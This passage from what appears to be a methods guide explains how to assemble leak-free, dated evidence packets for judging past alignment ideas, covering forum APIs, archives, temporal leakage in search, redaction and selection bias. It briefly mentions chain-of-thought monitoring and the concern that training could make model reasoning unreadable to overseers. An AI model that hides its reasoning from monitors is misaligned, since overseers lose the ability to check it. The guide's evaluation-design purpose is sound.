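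The history of infant sleep also raises the question of when an answer becomes knowable. Gilbert and colleagues found 40 studies comparing the sleeping positions of babies who died of SIDS with those of healthy babies. They added the studies one at a time in order of publication and recalculated the combined result each time. After only two studies, from 1965 and 1970, the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

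Nobody combined the two results at the time. Several researchers were collecting data, but no further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, and the first overview came out in 1988. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review from 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

The date of 1970 depends on the wording of the question, and another reasonable wording gives a date 16 years later. Some studies recorded only whether a baby slept on its front or in some other position. When Gilbert and colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions together, the result did not become statistically significant until 1986, after five studies. Combining side sleeping with back sleeping hides some of the harm of front sleeping if side sleeping is risky too.

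Even the earlier date assumes slightly more evidence than was available at the time. According to a note in the paper, the 1965 study's figures for back, side and front sleeping were published only in 1972, as a bar chart, and its author supplied the exact numbers for the review. Gilbert and colleagues also calculated the confidence interval for 1970 using the variation among all the studies, most of which did not exist yet. A packet with a vantage date of 31 December 1970 could therefore contain neither the chart nor that interval. One dated 31 December 1972 could contain the chart, from which a careful reader could have estimated the numbers.

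By then the danger was knowable in all three senses, but to very different degrees. People had stated it publicly. In 1944 the pathologist Harold Abramson noted that two-thirds of infants who died of apparent suffocation lay face down, and a childcare book warned against front sleeping in 1966. These warnings had little good evidence behind them, and a paediatrician had disputed Abramson's explanation in 1945. The two comparative studies were findable, but the conclusion they supported together was only inferable, and apparently nobody drew it.

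A case should mostly test what the judge can infer from evidence that could be found at the time. Testing whether the judge noticed a public warning is too easy when the preparer has put that warning in the packet, and it rewards agreement with whoever happened to be right. The inference must also be about as hard as it was then. If the packet for 1972 contained only the two studies of babies' sleeping position, the preparer would already have done the difficult part of seeing that they belonged together. The researchers treated position as one of many possible factors, alongside infection and bottle-feeding, and one doubted his own result because it held for babies' usual position but not for the position in which they were found dead.

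A fair packet would therefore include the research on the rival explanations, and a fair question would be "Which of these factors most deserves a larger study?" Sleeping position was a good answer in 1972. Gilbert and colleagues similarly claim only that the early results, even if too weak to change the advice, should have prompted researchers to publish more studies sooner. If the question had instead been whether front sleeping causes SIDS, it would still have been unresolved after ten years.

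This example has the fault described at the start of the section, because it is famous for its outcome. Two small studies with a wide confidence interval could easily have pointed to a factor that later research did not confirm, and nobody writes historical reviews of those factors. To test whether a judge can tell the two kinds of factor apart, a preparer would have to list all the risk factors for SIDS that researchers were discussing in 1972 and draw from them at random.

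## Where can the writings of a given date be found?

After fixing the idea, the vantage date and the question, the preparer has to find what people had written by that date. The forums are the best place to begin because they hold objections as well as proposals, and their posts link to papers and blogs. Text collections, paper repositories and web archives can fill some of the gaps.

### Forum posts and comments

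Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so one search covers both. LessWrong has a public programming interface that lets programs request data directly, using a query language called GraphQL, instead of reading web pages. Anyone can try it without programming by typing a request into the site's query page, which is at its usual address followed by `/graphiql`.

The form of these requests has changed over the years. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* (2018) puts the conditions in a block called `terms`, and its author has since said that much of the guide is out of date. Newer requests on LessWrong use `selector` instead. The older form lists the name of a view, such as `new`, alongside the dates and the maximum number of results. In the newer form, the view has its own braces for conditions and the maximum goes outside them. A request for the posts of December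 2022 then looks like this:

```
{
  posts(
    selector: { new: { after: "2022-12-01", before: "2023-01-01" } }
    limit: 500
  ) {
    results {
      _id
      title
      pageUrl
      postedAt
      user { username }
    }
  }
}
```

The two date conditions come from the older form, so the preparer should first set the limit to 1 and check that the returned post is from December 2022. If the site returns an error, the documentation pane beside the query lists the conditions the view accepts. It also helps to request an extra day at each end and check `postedAt` by eye, because times are in UTC. A post published in California on the evening of 31 December carries the date 1 January.

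LessWrong also returns an error when a request skips more than about 2,000 results, which is a problem for long lists. The Effective Altruism Forum shares LessWrong's code, and a commenter there got around the same error by requesting one range of dates at a time (*Database dumps of the EA Forum*, 2021). Requesting one month at a time should work for LessWrong, which has averaged fewer than 200 posts a month.

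Comments need their own search, since people often criticise an idea under somebody else's post. The interface lists recent comments under `allRecentComments`. The limit on skipping results used to make comments older than a few weeks unreachable, but LessWrong's developers have since added `before` and `after` options to the list.

The preparer can then fetch the text of each post. LessWrong publishes a list of plain-text routes intended for AI agents, which people can use too. One route returns a post when given its `_id`, and another returns the comments under it. The comments route can sort from oldest to newest, so the preparer can read down to the vantage date and stop. None of the listed routes can filter by date, so the GraphQL request has to come first. All of them return the current text, including the author's later additions.

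A request like the one above misses drafts, posts that the author has deleted, and posts that moderators rejected. One user downloaded the rejected posts in bulk through a separate view, `rejected`. The request can also miss short notes, which LessWrong calls quick takes and stores as comments. That is a loss for anyone studying what researchers thought of their own field, since Larks explained the end of the annual alignment reviews in a quick take.

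The date field can also be unreliable. In 2023, someone analysing Effective Altruism Forum posts found one dated 1972, long before the forum existed. An author who copies an old blog post to a forum may give it the original date, and the comments then begin years after the date shown. In that case the preparer should look for the original blog post.

GreaterWrong is the simplest choice for a preparer who doesn't want to write queries. It displays LessWrong's posts and comments in a plainer layout and lets the reader browse them by year and month. It gets everything from the same interface, so it has the same gaps. Its list of recent comments also fails after about 2,000 entries. Anyone who plans to download much of the site should write to its administrators first.

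To follow one person's opinions, the preparer can use a browser add-on. *LessWrong/EAF Power Reader and User Archive (userscript)* describes one that saves everything a user has written on either forum and searches it by date, score or the person the user was replying to. Suppose a researcher left a doubtful comment under the original proposal in August 2022. A search of their writing up to December might show whether they later explained the doubt in full, perhaps in a thread on another subject that a keyword search would miss.

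### Ready-made collections

Downloading a whole forum is sometimes easier than querying it. *lesswrong 260509* is a copy of 45,933 LessWrong posts and 906,338 comments that an anonymous user collected between 6 and 9 May 2026. Every post and comment has a timestamp, and each comment records which comment it replies to, so a program can remove everything posted after the vantage date and reconstruct the remaining threads. The copy leaves out quick takes. Its votes and scores date from May 2026, so the preparer should delete them. An AI program wrote the description of the collection, so the preparer should compare a few posts with the live site before relying on it. The uploader found no licence for the text, so the preparer should also check the law before republishing long passages in a packet.

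According to that description, half the posts have four comments or fewer, and about a quarter have none. If nobody objected under a proposal, the most likely reason is that few people commented, so the preparer should look for objections elsewhere before concluding that there were none.

The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* covers more kinds of writing. It grew out of a 2022 analysis of the field by Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, and volunteers now maintain it. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, had 14,271 documents in October 2024. They include:

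- research papers from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal;
- selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum;
- whole blogs, including those of OpenAI, DeepMind's safety researchers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and individuals such as Jacob Steinhardt and Victoria Krakovna;
- YouTube channels, course readings and documents that the volunteers added by hand.

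Every document has a `date_published` field in UTC. The preparer can load one source or all of them and keep the rows dated on or before the vantage date. Each row includes the full text, so a keyword search across blogs, papers and forum posts takes seconds instead of the days it would take on the separate websites.

The dataset is much better for finding documents than for deciding that none exist. One of its maintainers wrote in 2026 that the Hugging Face copy was out of date and that the collection program still did not fetch comments, and recommended starting from the program's code instead. A dossier with a vantage date in 2022 doesn't need documents from 2025, but it does need the comments, because they contain many of the objections. The volunteers also chose the forum posts, perhaps years after some of them appeared, and may have favoured posts that had become well known. They warn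 in their description that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

Another collection, from 2026, contains nearly 4,000 AI safety papers published since 2020. Its creator asked the language model Claude to find as many safety papers as it could and added existing lists, which gave about 350 papers. The creator then gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those 350, and Claude read about 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. Claude also summarised each paper and tagged it by subject, so readers can easily find papers on a particular technique.

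This method favours work that is linked to other work by citations. The creator acknowledges that blog posts and other work without an arXiv version are underrepresented, and that the results depend on the 350 starting papers. Readers quickly noticed that the collection had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published research on the inner workings of neural networks, and that it lacked two Anthropic papers whose arXiv versions had almost no citations.

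The method is also weaker for older papers, which matters more for a dossier. A paper outside the original 350 could get in only by citing three of them. A 2020 paper generally could not cite those published later, while a 2025 paper could cite nearly all of them. The creator suspects that 2020 and 2021 have the most gaps. A preparer can use the collection as an index but should keep its summaries and novelty scores out of the packet, since a model wrote them in 2026.

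Keyword searches of any collection can miss older documents that use different terms for the same idea. For example, a search for "chain-of-thought monitoring" will miss discussions from 2022 that called it "externalized reasoning oversight". *Show LW* introduces Alignment Scry, a service that can search arXiv, LessWrong and an archive of tweets by meaning as well as by exact words. The preparer can describe the idea in a sentence, note what the older documents call it, and run the dated searches again with those words. The preparer still needs to check the date of each result.

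### Papers and laboratory blogs

Authors often revise a paper after posting it on arXiv. They may add an experiment, answer a critic or cite work from the following year, and the ordinary link leads to the newest version. The first version is the safe one to use because it can't contain anything written after its date. arXiv lists every version with its date under "Submission history" on the paper's page, and adding `v1` to the paper's identifier opens the first.

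If the authors corrected a mistake before the vantage date, the preparer should include the corrected version too. Otherwise the judge may reject the idea because of an error the authors had already fixed. The preparer should leave out a second version from after the vantage date, even if it only corrects a misprint, because checking that nothing else changed takes longer than using the first version.

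arXiv's advanced search can filter by date, but it offers a choice between the original submission date and the most recent one. The original date is the right choice. A search by the most recent date would skip a paper from 2021 that its authors revised in 2024, and authors are probably more likely to keep revising papers that attracted attention. The search also looks at current titles and abstracts. If the authors renamed their method in a later version, a search for the old name may fail, and the preparer will have to find the paper through a citation or a forum post from the time.

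Peer reviews can provide dated objections. Some machine learning conferences publish their reviews on OpenReview, and a review from November 2022 records what an informed reader doubted that month. The same page usually shows whether the conference accepted the paper, so the preparer should copy out the review instead of linking to it.

Laboratory reports and blog posts are harder to find because organisations rename themselves and rebuild their websites. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and DeepMind moved to a new web address in 2023. Older links to their work may lead to an error message or a general page. The old address is usually the best clue, and forum posts preserve many of these. About 12% of the posts in *lesswrong 260509* are link posts, which mainly send readers to a page elsewhere, and the collection stores that page's address in its own field. A preparer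 can extract the addresses from the link posts of the right months. Bibliographies of papers from the period and the references at the end of Larks's reviews are also good sources.

If the preparer has a document's old web address, they can look for a capture in a web archive. Without the address, they can search for the exact title in quotation marks, then check the authors' personal websites, where researchers often keep copies. A copy found this way may be a later draft, so the preparer should compare it with any passages that people quoted at the time and note any differences in wording in the packet.

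Confirming a date takes two independent pieces of evidence. A blog's own date is weak evidence, since the owner can change it. An archive capture shows that the page existed by the capture date, although the page may be much older. A dated comment that discusses the document also shows that it was public by then. If a post is dated March 2021 and somebody quoted it on LessWrong that April, a vantage date of 31 December 2021 is safe. If the earliest other evidence of the post is from 2023, the preparer should leave it out.

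### Captures in the Wayback Machine

The Wayback Machine is the Internet Archive's collection of captured web pages. When the preparer pastes a page's address into the search box, a calendar shows the days on which the archive captured the page, and clicking a day shows the times. The preparer needs the last capture on or before the vantage date, and should check the time in the capture's address because links in a capture can lead to pages captured years later.

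A text list is quicker for checking many pages. The archive's CDX server takes an address and returns one line for each capture, with its time and a code showing whether the page loaded properly. The options `from` and `to` restrict the dates, and `collapse=digest` leaves out a capture if its contents are identical to those of the one before. With `matchType=prefix`, the server lists captures of every page whose address begins with the given address, which can turn up a laboratory's old blog posts even when nobody remembers their titles.

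A forum post may have captures under three addresses, because LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong each display it. If the archive has no capture of the LessWrong page from the right months, the other two addresses may have one.

Web archives have captured many pages that are no longer online, but far from all. The Internet Archive's April 2026 post *Gone but Not Forgotten* examines 5.4 million addresses that the Pew Research Center had sampled from the web of 2013 to 2023. About 26% no longer worked. The Wayback Machine had captures of most of those, but about 10% of the sample was neither online nor archived there.

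Older pages were less likely to survive. In a sample of general web pages, 38% of those from 2013 were dead. The archive had captured about 38% of the dead pages, or roughly 15% of all the 2013 pages, so about 23% were neither live nor archived. The post's opening summary wrongly gives 15% as the share of dead pages that the archive rescued, and the Internet Archive's help page repeats the mistake.

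A preparer can probably recover a smaller share of pages than these numbers suggest. The analysis counts a page as rescued if the archive has any capture of it, whereas a packet needs one from before the vantage date. It also includes captures whose contents were not checked, and some may show only an error message. The archive's record for the last three years of the sample is nearly complete partly because it had recently added the same collection of pages from which Pew drew the sample. On the other hand, alignment researchers often link to one another's work, and pages that many others link to may be more likely to be captured. Nobody appears to have measured this for alignment writing.

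A further 18% of the 5.4 million pages still worked but had no capture. The preparer should therefore use the archive's "Save Page Now" function on every live page that goes into a packet. A capture made today can't show what the page contained in 2022, but it lets others check later what the preparer saw.

Future dossiers may have fewer captures to draw on, because many news outlets now block the Internet Archive's crawlers, the programs that collect pages. According to DW's *Digital memory at stake* (2026), at least 241 outlets in nine countries were doing so by April 2026, including the New York Times, the Guardian and Le Monde. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive to train models, although the Internet Archive's help page quotes a journalist who found that many had acted without evidence of this happening to them. The same page lists a Nieman Lab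 headline from 20 May 2026 that gives a figure of more than 340 local news outlets limiting the archive's access. That figure covers only local outlets, so comparing it with DW's doesn't give a rate of growth.

These reports name news organisations that block the Internet Archive. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) also names Reddit, which barred the archive in 2025. None of the reports names LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or any AI laboratory. LessWrong provides plain-text routes for AI agents, which suggests that its owners don't share the publishers' worry about machine readers. The blocking is therefore more likely to affect background material, such as press reports about who left a laboratory or Reddit discussions of a paper, than the alignment writings themselves.

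Such lists go out of date, so a preparer should test each site a case depends on. One test is to check whether the archive has captured the site's front page in the last few weeks. Another is to read the site's `robots.txt` file, where owners tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The file alone is not enough, because owners can also block crawlers without listing the block there.

### What no archive holds

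Much of what alignment researchers knew in 2022 was never made public. They circulated drafts as private documents and argued in chat channels and at workshops, and laboratories chose not to publish some results. The Wayback Machine can't archive pages behind a login, and you can't tell from public writings how much is missing.

Asking the researchers now is a poor substitute for finding what they wrote at the time. They know how the idea turned out, and people in Fischhoff and Beyth's study misremembered their own forecasts within months. If a researcher shares a clearly dated email from the time, the preparer can use it but should label it as private, because a judge who relies on it has an advantage over an outsider at the vantage date, who could not have read it.

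A packet should begin with a short note on coverage. For externalized reasoning oversight, with a vantage date of 31 December 2022, the note might read:

> The search covered LessWrong posts and comments from January 2020 to December 2022, arXiv first versions, and three laboratory blogs. It did not cover Reddit, Twitter or podcasts. One private document linked from a comment and the slides of one talk are missing. Laboratories may have had unpublished results on this subject.

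The note lists places where the preparer looked and found nothing separately from places where nobody looked. If the packet contains no criticism, the judge can then give its absence more weight if the search was wide. Every document listed under "Missing" should be mentioned in some public text from before the vantage date, so that the judge learns only what a reader could have known then.

The note can give away the outcome. Suppose a company disclosed in 2024 that it had tried the method in 2022 and given up. If the packet said "one company's internal trial is unavailable", the judge would learn that a trial took place and could guess how it went. The preparer should leave the trial out of the note and put it in the outcome key, with a remark that no outsider could have known of it. Every packet should include the same sentence about unpublished results, because a judge who found it in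 only one would suspect that laboratory of withholding results.

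## How do later events get into old pages, and how are they removed?

Most search engines can limit results to pages from before a chosen date, and a preparer might rely on this to keep later events out of a packet. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages through Google's `before:` filter, with the question's opening date as the limit. They did the same with DuckDuckGo's date filter, which gave usable results for 389 questions.

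A language model read every page and scored any information from after the limit on a five-point scale:

- 0: nothing later, or nothing relevant to the question;
- 1: later information on the topic that would not change a forecast;
- 2: a weak hint about the answer;
- 3: a major hint, or the answer to part of the question;
- 4: the answer itself.

About a third of the pages contained later information. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major leak (a score of 3 or 4), and 41% had a page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

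These shares count a question as leaky if any of its 100 or so pages leaks, so a packet of ten documents would usually be less likely to contain a leak. The scoring model also made mistakes. Two people checked 134 pages, and their scores matched the model's on 76% of them, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. The model gave 23 pages a 4, and the two people agreed on 18 of these and gave the other five a 3. The share of direct answers may therefore be a little high, but those five pages still had serious leaks.

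Older pages are more likely to contain later information because people have had longer to change them. In Google results, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. The share would probably be even higher for a vantage date in 2019.

To see how much the leaks matter, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one direct answer. They measured error with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. With leak-free pages the model scored 0.242, hardly better than the 0.244 it scored with no pages. With only the pages rated 3 or 4, it scored 0.108. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, since many have no direct answer to find.

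Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that even a partial leak can badly distort a forecast's score, because the score squares the error. Suppose a judge who doesn't know the outcome would give a 40% probability to an event that did happen, and a hint moves them halfway to the truth, to 70%. The error falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3, but the squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

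El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past a date filter. First, owners update old pages. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but covered launches through 2023. Second, the material around an article changes. A 2016 article returned for the same question contained no later information, but the list of related articles on its page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Third, dates can be wrong. One page listed its last update as 2020 but also said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Fourth, an omission can be informative. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran covered 1951 to 2025 without mentioning a war, which practically answers whether there would be one by 2024.

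The researchers recommend stronger safeguards or frozen web snapshots, such as those in the benchmark Bench to the Future, but they did not test whether any remedy works.

### An old forum post, piece by piece

A web page can contain material newer than the post it displays. Suppose a preparer wants to include *Introducing Pastcasting*, the 2022 LessWrong post that announced Pastcasting, in a packet with a vantage date of 31 December 2022. The GreaterWrong copy ends by listing four places that link to the post. Three date from September 2022, but the fourth, "Voting Results for the 2022 Review", is from 2 February 2024. LessWrong users vote each year on which older posts have proved valuable, so a judge would learn from this link that people still remembered the post more than a year later.

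The three links from 2022 also reveal later information, because each shows its current vote total. One of the comments also seems to have been written later, as part of the yearly vote. The commenter admits they haven't used the tool much "since it was announced" and asks someone who has to review it.

| Part of the page | What it can give away | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the post | Corrections and second thoughts | Use the last capture from before the vantage date |
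| Comments | Results, retractions, late praise | Delete those posted after the vantage date and put the rest in date order |
| Vote totals | How popular the post became | Remove them from every document |
| Tags | Names that people coined later | Remove them all |
| Backlinks | Later posts about the idea | Remove the list and search separately for earlier posts |
| Review notes and awards | Readers' opinions years afterwards | Remove them all |
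| Recommended posts | What the site promotes today | Remove them all |

Copying the wanted parts of a saved page into a blank file is safer than deleting the unwanted parts. The preparer copies the title, author, date, text and early comments, so anything they overlook stays out of the packet.

Forums often put the comments with the most votes first, so an objection that turned out to be right may have climbed to the top over several years. Sorting the comments by date removes the effect of later votes on their order. A judge at the vantage date could have seen the votes cast by then, so an early capture of the page is a legitimate source for vote totals. But if only some documents have such a capture, leaving out all the totals is simpler.

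Edits are the hardest leaks to deal with. *Calibration Practice*, a post about practising on resolved Metaculus questions, now opens with the line "Edit: there is now a cool app for this over here" and a link to Pastcasting. The edit has no date. The same message appears further down the page, so a preparer who cut only the first line would leave the second copy in.

That author labelled the edit, but another might soften a claim after a critic proved right and leave no sign of the change in the current text. If there is no early capture and the text differs from passages that people quoted at the time, the preparer should include only the quoted passages or leave the post out. People can also edit old comments, so a comment's date does not guarantee that its text was written then.

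### Captures that mix dates

An early capture avoids most of these problems because it preserves the text, comments and votes together. But web archives can also introduce later material. If a preparer requests a page from the Wayback Machine for 31 December 2022 and there is no capture from that day, it shows the nearest one, which could be from March 2023.

Following links makes this worse, because each click resets the target date to that of the page on screen. Ainsworth and Nelson (2013), in *Evaluating Sliding and Sticky Target Policies by Measuring Temporal Drift*, opened a capture of a university department's home page from 14 May 2005. A link led to a page from 22 April, and the link back led to a version of the home page from 31 March, 44 days earlier than the one they had first opened. Only the dates in the address and the archive's banner showed the change.

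A program then attempted 200,000 random walks through the archive, following up to 50 links each time. Roughly 4% of the pages it reached were more than a year from the target date. When the program kept the original target date throughout, the average drift from that date stayed below 30 days. A preparer can get the same benefit by looking up each link's original address separately instead of clicking through. The archive has grown a lot since 2013, so typical drift is probably smaller now.

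A single capture can also combine parts from different times. A web page usually consists of a main file plus images, style files and other pieces. An archive often saves these on different days and displays them together under the date of the main file. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, found that the parts belonged to the same time in at most 38.7% of archived pages, and that at most 17.9% were also complete. A mismatched part is often harmless to a dossier, since a logo from the wrong year reveals nothing. A chart that an author later replaced under the same file name is more dangerous because it may show later events.

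On some sites, an archived page's main text can come from the wrong date because the main file is nearly empty and a script fetches the text when somebody opens the page. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) studied CNN's home page, which began to work this way in April 2015. Until July 2016, the Internet Archive rarely saved the files that held the stories, so when a reader opens a capture from that period, the archive uses the file it has with the closest date. In almost 15,000 captures, the stories below the main headline come from a file saved more than two days before or after the page, with a difference of up to 90 days. A capture from 1 November 2015 shows stories from January 2016.

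Readers are unlikely to notice when an archived copy of CNN's home page contains stories from another date, because the page doesn't show the date. The Wayback Machine's "About this capture" panel gives the dates of a page's parts, but it leaves out JSON files, which CNN came to use for its stories. Adding `id_` directly after the timestamp in the capture's address is a better check, because it displays the main file as the archive saved it. If the post's text is in that file, it dates from the time of the capture. If the file contains almost no text, the words came from another file and the preparer needs separate evidence of their date.

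The archive's "Save Page Now" function avoids the problem by loading the page in a browser and saving all the parts together. Weigle and colleagues saw similar behaviour on another newspaper's site but did not measure how common it is. A preparer should therefore test one or two captures from every site the dossier relies on, and check that the main file contains the comments as well as the post.

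### How to cut a leak out of a document

When no clean copy exists, the preparer has to redact. British officials redact whenever they release part of a confidential record, and The National Archives' *Redaction Toolkit* sets out rules for them. Many of these rules suit a dossier, including the first, which is to work on a copy and keep the original.

The preparer should delete leaks rather than hide them. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns against drawing a black rectangle over text that remains in the file (*How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?*). *Calibration Practice* includes a few lines of code that hide the answers on Metaculus's list of questions. This works for a person practising alone, but the answers remain in the page's code, where a language model could read them. Plain text is the safest format for a packet because it has no hidden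 parts.

A preparer should remove the whole comment, paragraph or footnote that contains later information, because the words around a smaller cut can reveal what is missing. The National Archives generally tell officials to remove only the secret words, because the public has a right to the rest, but a preparer has no duty to keep the rest. In the toolkit's example, one paragraph mentions reports from "overt sources" and the next has had the words "covert sources" removed. A reader can guess the missing words unless the officials remove "overt sources" too. Similarly, if a post reads "Edit: [removed], so I no longer believe section 3", the judge can still see that the writer later rejected section 3. If a document no longer makes sense after the cuts, the preparer should leave it out of the packet.

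**Mask evenly.** A gap tells the judge that something happened later, and a long gap suggests that it was important. The National Archives advise disguising the size and shape of deletions. In a dossier, the preparer can leave no marks in the text and put the same statement at the front of every packet:

> The preparer has removed vote totals, tags, links from other pages, and any edits or comments from after the vantage date.

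The judge then knows the general rule but not which documents it affected. File names and the table of contents need the same care. If a 2022 post is saved as "early-CoT-monitoring.txt", the judge can tell that the idea later acquired a new name and a following.

A preparer should quote an argument in its author's words or leave it out, never paraphrase it. Someone who knows the outcome may make the objection that proved right sound a little clearer than it was. Fischhoff's students changed their view of which statements mattered after reading an ending, and the same could happen to someone writing a summary. If a document is too long, the preparer can drop whole sections by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the introduction and the discussion.

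**Keep a log.** The log should identify the document, the exact place and the reason for each cut. The ICO also recommends recording who made the cut and when, keeping labelled copies of both versions, and having somebody review at least a sample. An entry might read:

> Document 7, comment 12, paragraph 2. Reason: mentions a paper from 2023. Cut by R.M. on 4 December 2026.

The log of cuts has to stay sealed with the outcome key until the judge has recorded a final verdict, because the reasons for the cuts describe the later information that was removed.

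### Using a language model as a filter

Developers of forecasting systems have used language models to check pages for hints of later events, because reading hundreds of pages by hand is tedious. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed a filter between a forecasting model and the live web. It blocks any search result or page that carries a date after the cutoff or gives away the answer. On 61 questions, the filter lowered the scores of five forecasting models by 25 to 37 points out of 100.

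Much of that fall came from losing access to the answers. One question asked for the closing value of Japan's Nikkei share index on 23 January 2026. A model gave the exact figure, 53,846.87, in all three attempts without the filter and missed it in all three with the filter. In one of the filtered attempts, it relied on an undated LinkedIn post that the filter had let through, which quoted the index's value on a different day.

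Some of the fall may also come from losing legitimate evidence. The filter is given the correct answer, which helps it recognise spoilers, but Chai and colleagues acknowledge that it can also block an article from before the cutoff that strongly hints at what later happened. In a dossier, this would remove writing by people who correctly predicted later events.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by withholding the question and the answer from its filter, which receives only a search result and the cutoff date and removes results that contain later information. After this filter and a date limit on the search, 1.37% of the remaining results still leaked later information. If leaks occur independently, a packet of 30 such results has about a 34% chance of containing at least one. The audit checked search results, which are short, and a full page has more text that could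 contain a leak.

It makes sense to start with a model that does not know the outcome and have it mark suspicious passages without deleting them. The preparer can then decide what to cut, and a second reader can check the result.

### Leaks through the choice of documents

A packet with no later information can still reveal the outcome through what the preparer included or left out. Suppose a 2022 article confidently predicted that a method would fail, and its author added in 2024 that the method had worked. A preparer who discards the article because of the update also removes an argument for the wrong answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that this makes forecasters look better than they are. The preparer should therefore try to recover the original version or cut the update before discarding the document.

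Search engines also add bias because they rank old pages using present-day information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, a prominent result explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that date with American elections before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The researchers can't prove why these pages ranked so high, but later events are the obvious explanation.

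A preparer who searches for objections to an alignment idea will probably first see the ones that later became famous. A plain keyword search of a downloaded collection avoids this, because it doesn't use later popularity to rank results. Including whole comment threads instead of picking the best comments also helps. If there are too many documents, the preparer can draw some at random. One rule for every case might be to include the original proposal, all comments from its first month, and up to ten other documents drawn at random from the search results.

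To test whether the choice of documents still reveals the outcomes, the preparer can give somebody only the titles, dates and lengths of each case's documents and ask them to guess what happened. Some success is reasonable, since a long and lively debate may have been a good sign at the time. But if the guesses are far better than those of judges who read the full packets, the selection is flawed. Paleka and colleagues report a similar check on forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of one set of yes/no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts in how the questions were written.

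A question's deadline can also leak its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Someone who knows the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A dossier question's deadline should already have passed, so that either answer would be known by now.

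### Disguising a famous case

None of this helps when the judge already knows the story. Business schools avoid this problem with Carter Racing, a well-known case by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin. Students play the owner of a motor-racing team whose engine has failed in 7 of its last 24 races. They have to decide whether to enter an important race, with prize money and a big sponsorship deal at stake (*NASA, the Space Shuttle Challenger and Decision-making*, 2026).

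A later version, *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021), changes the names but keeps the dilemma. The engine mechanic suspects that cold weather damages a gasket. The chief mechanic disagrees and has drawn a chart of the failures against temperature that shows no clear pattern. It is 40°F on the morning of the race, and the coldest race so far was at 53°F. The owner has an hour to decide.

The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in its booster rockets. They and their managers looked at the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place at both low and high temperatures, but did not compare them with the undamaged flights, which had all taken place in mild or warm weather. Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. A former student recalls in the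 forum thread *Carter Racing Exercise?* that the class learned about the parallel only after making a decision.

The disguise works because it keeps the main test, which is whether students notice that the chart leaves out the 17 races without a failure and ask about them. But it changes the stakes. A new engine costs $20,000, so choosing to race doesn't show that a student would have risked seven lives. Franklin's *A Challenging Case of Data Analysis* stays closer to the original by using the figures from the official report on the disaster and removing only the trial numbers, though the word "Challenging" in its title is a clue for anyone who already suspects the answer.

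Alignment ideas are much harder to disguise because the judge usually has to assess their technical details. For externalized reasoning oversight, a preparer could replace the language model and its overseer with accountants who have to explain their decisions to an auditor. But one of the main worries in 2022 was that training might push a model towards reasoning that humans can't read. Accountants don't go through such training, so the disguised case would leave out the problem the judge most needed to assess.

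A lighter disguise would keep the technical content and mask names and other identifying details, but research on financial texts suggests that even this can remove information needed to interpret the text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is probably bad news if the company is a struggling shop chain, but it may be a sign of discipline if the company is a profitable technology firm. With the name and number masked, a reader can't tell the two announcements apart.

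Wu and colleagues used a language model to estimate, from transcripts of companies' calls with investors, the chance that each company's credit rating would fall. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the outcomes. The estimates were more accurate with the original transcripts than with masked ones. When the researchers combined the two estimates, the masked one added nothing statistically significant.

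They then masked the transcripts again, leaving one kind of detail visible each time. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered much more of the lost accuracy than keeping places. About 41% of the loss occurred because the model relied on different evidence or found none, and the rest because it cited the same passage but interpreted it differently.

By contrast, an earlier paper, Glasserman and Lin's *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), found that removing company names improved an older model's reading of financial news, because information about the companies learned in training interfered with that reading. The evidence was only borderline significant for news from after the model's training, and Wu and colleagues found that original headlines worked better than masked ones. Still, names could both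 help and interfere in a dossier. A famous researcher's name gives the judge some evidence of an objection's likely quality, but may also lead the judge to defer to it.

These experiments tested language models on financial texts, so they can't show how much information a person would lose when reading a masked alignment post. They do suggest keeping details that can change what a result means, such as the size of the model, the number of trials and the resources of the group behind the experiment.

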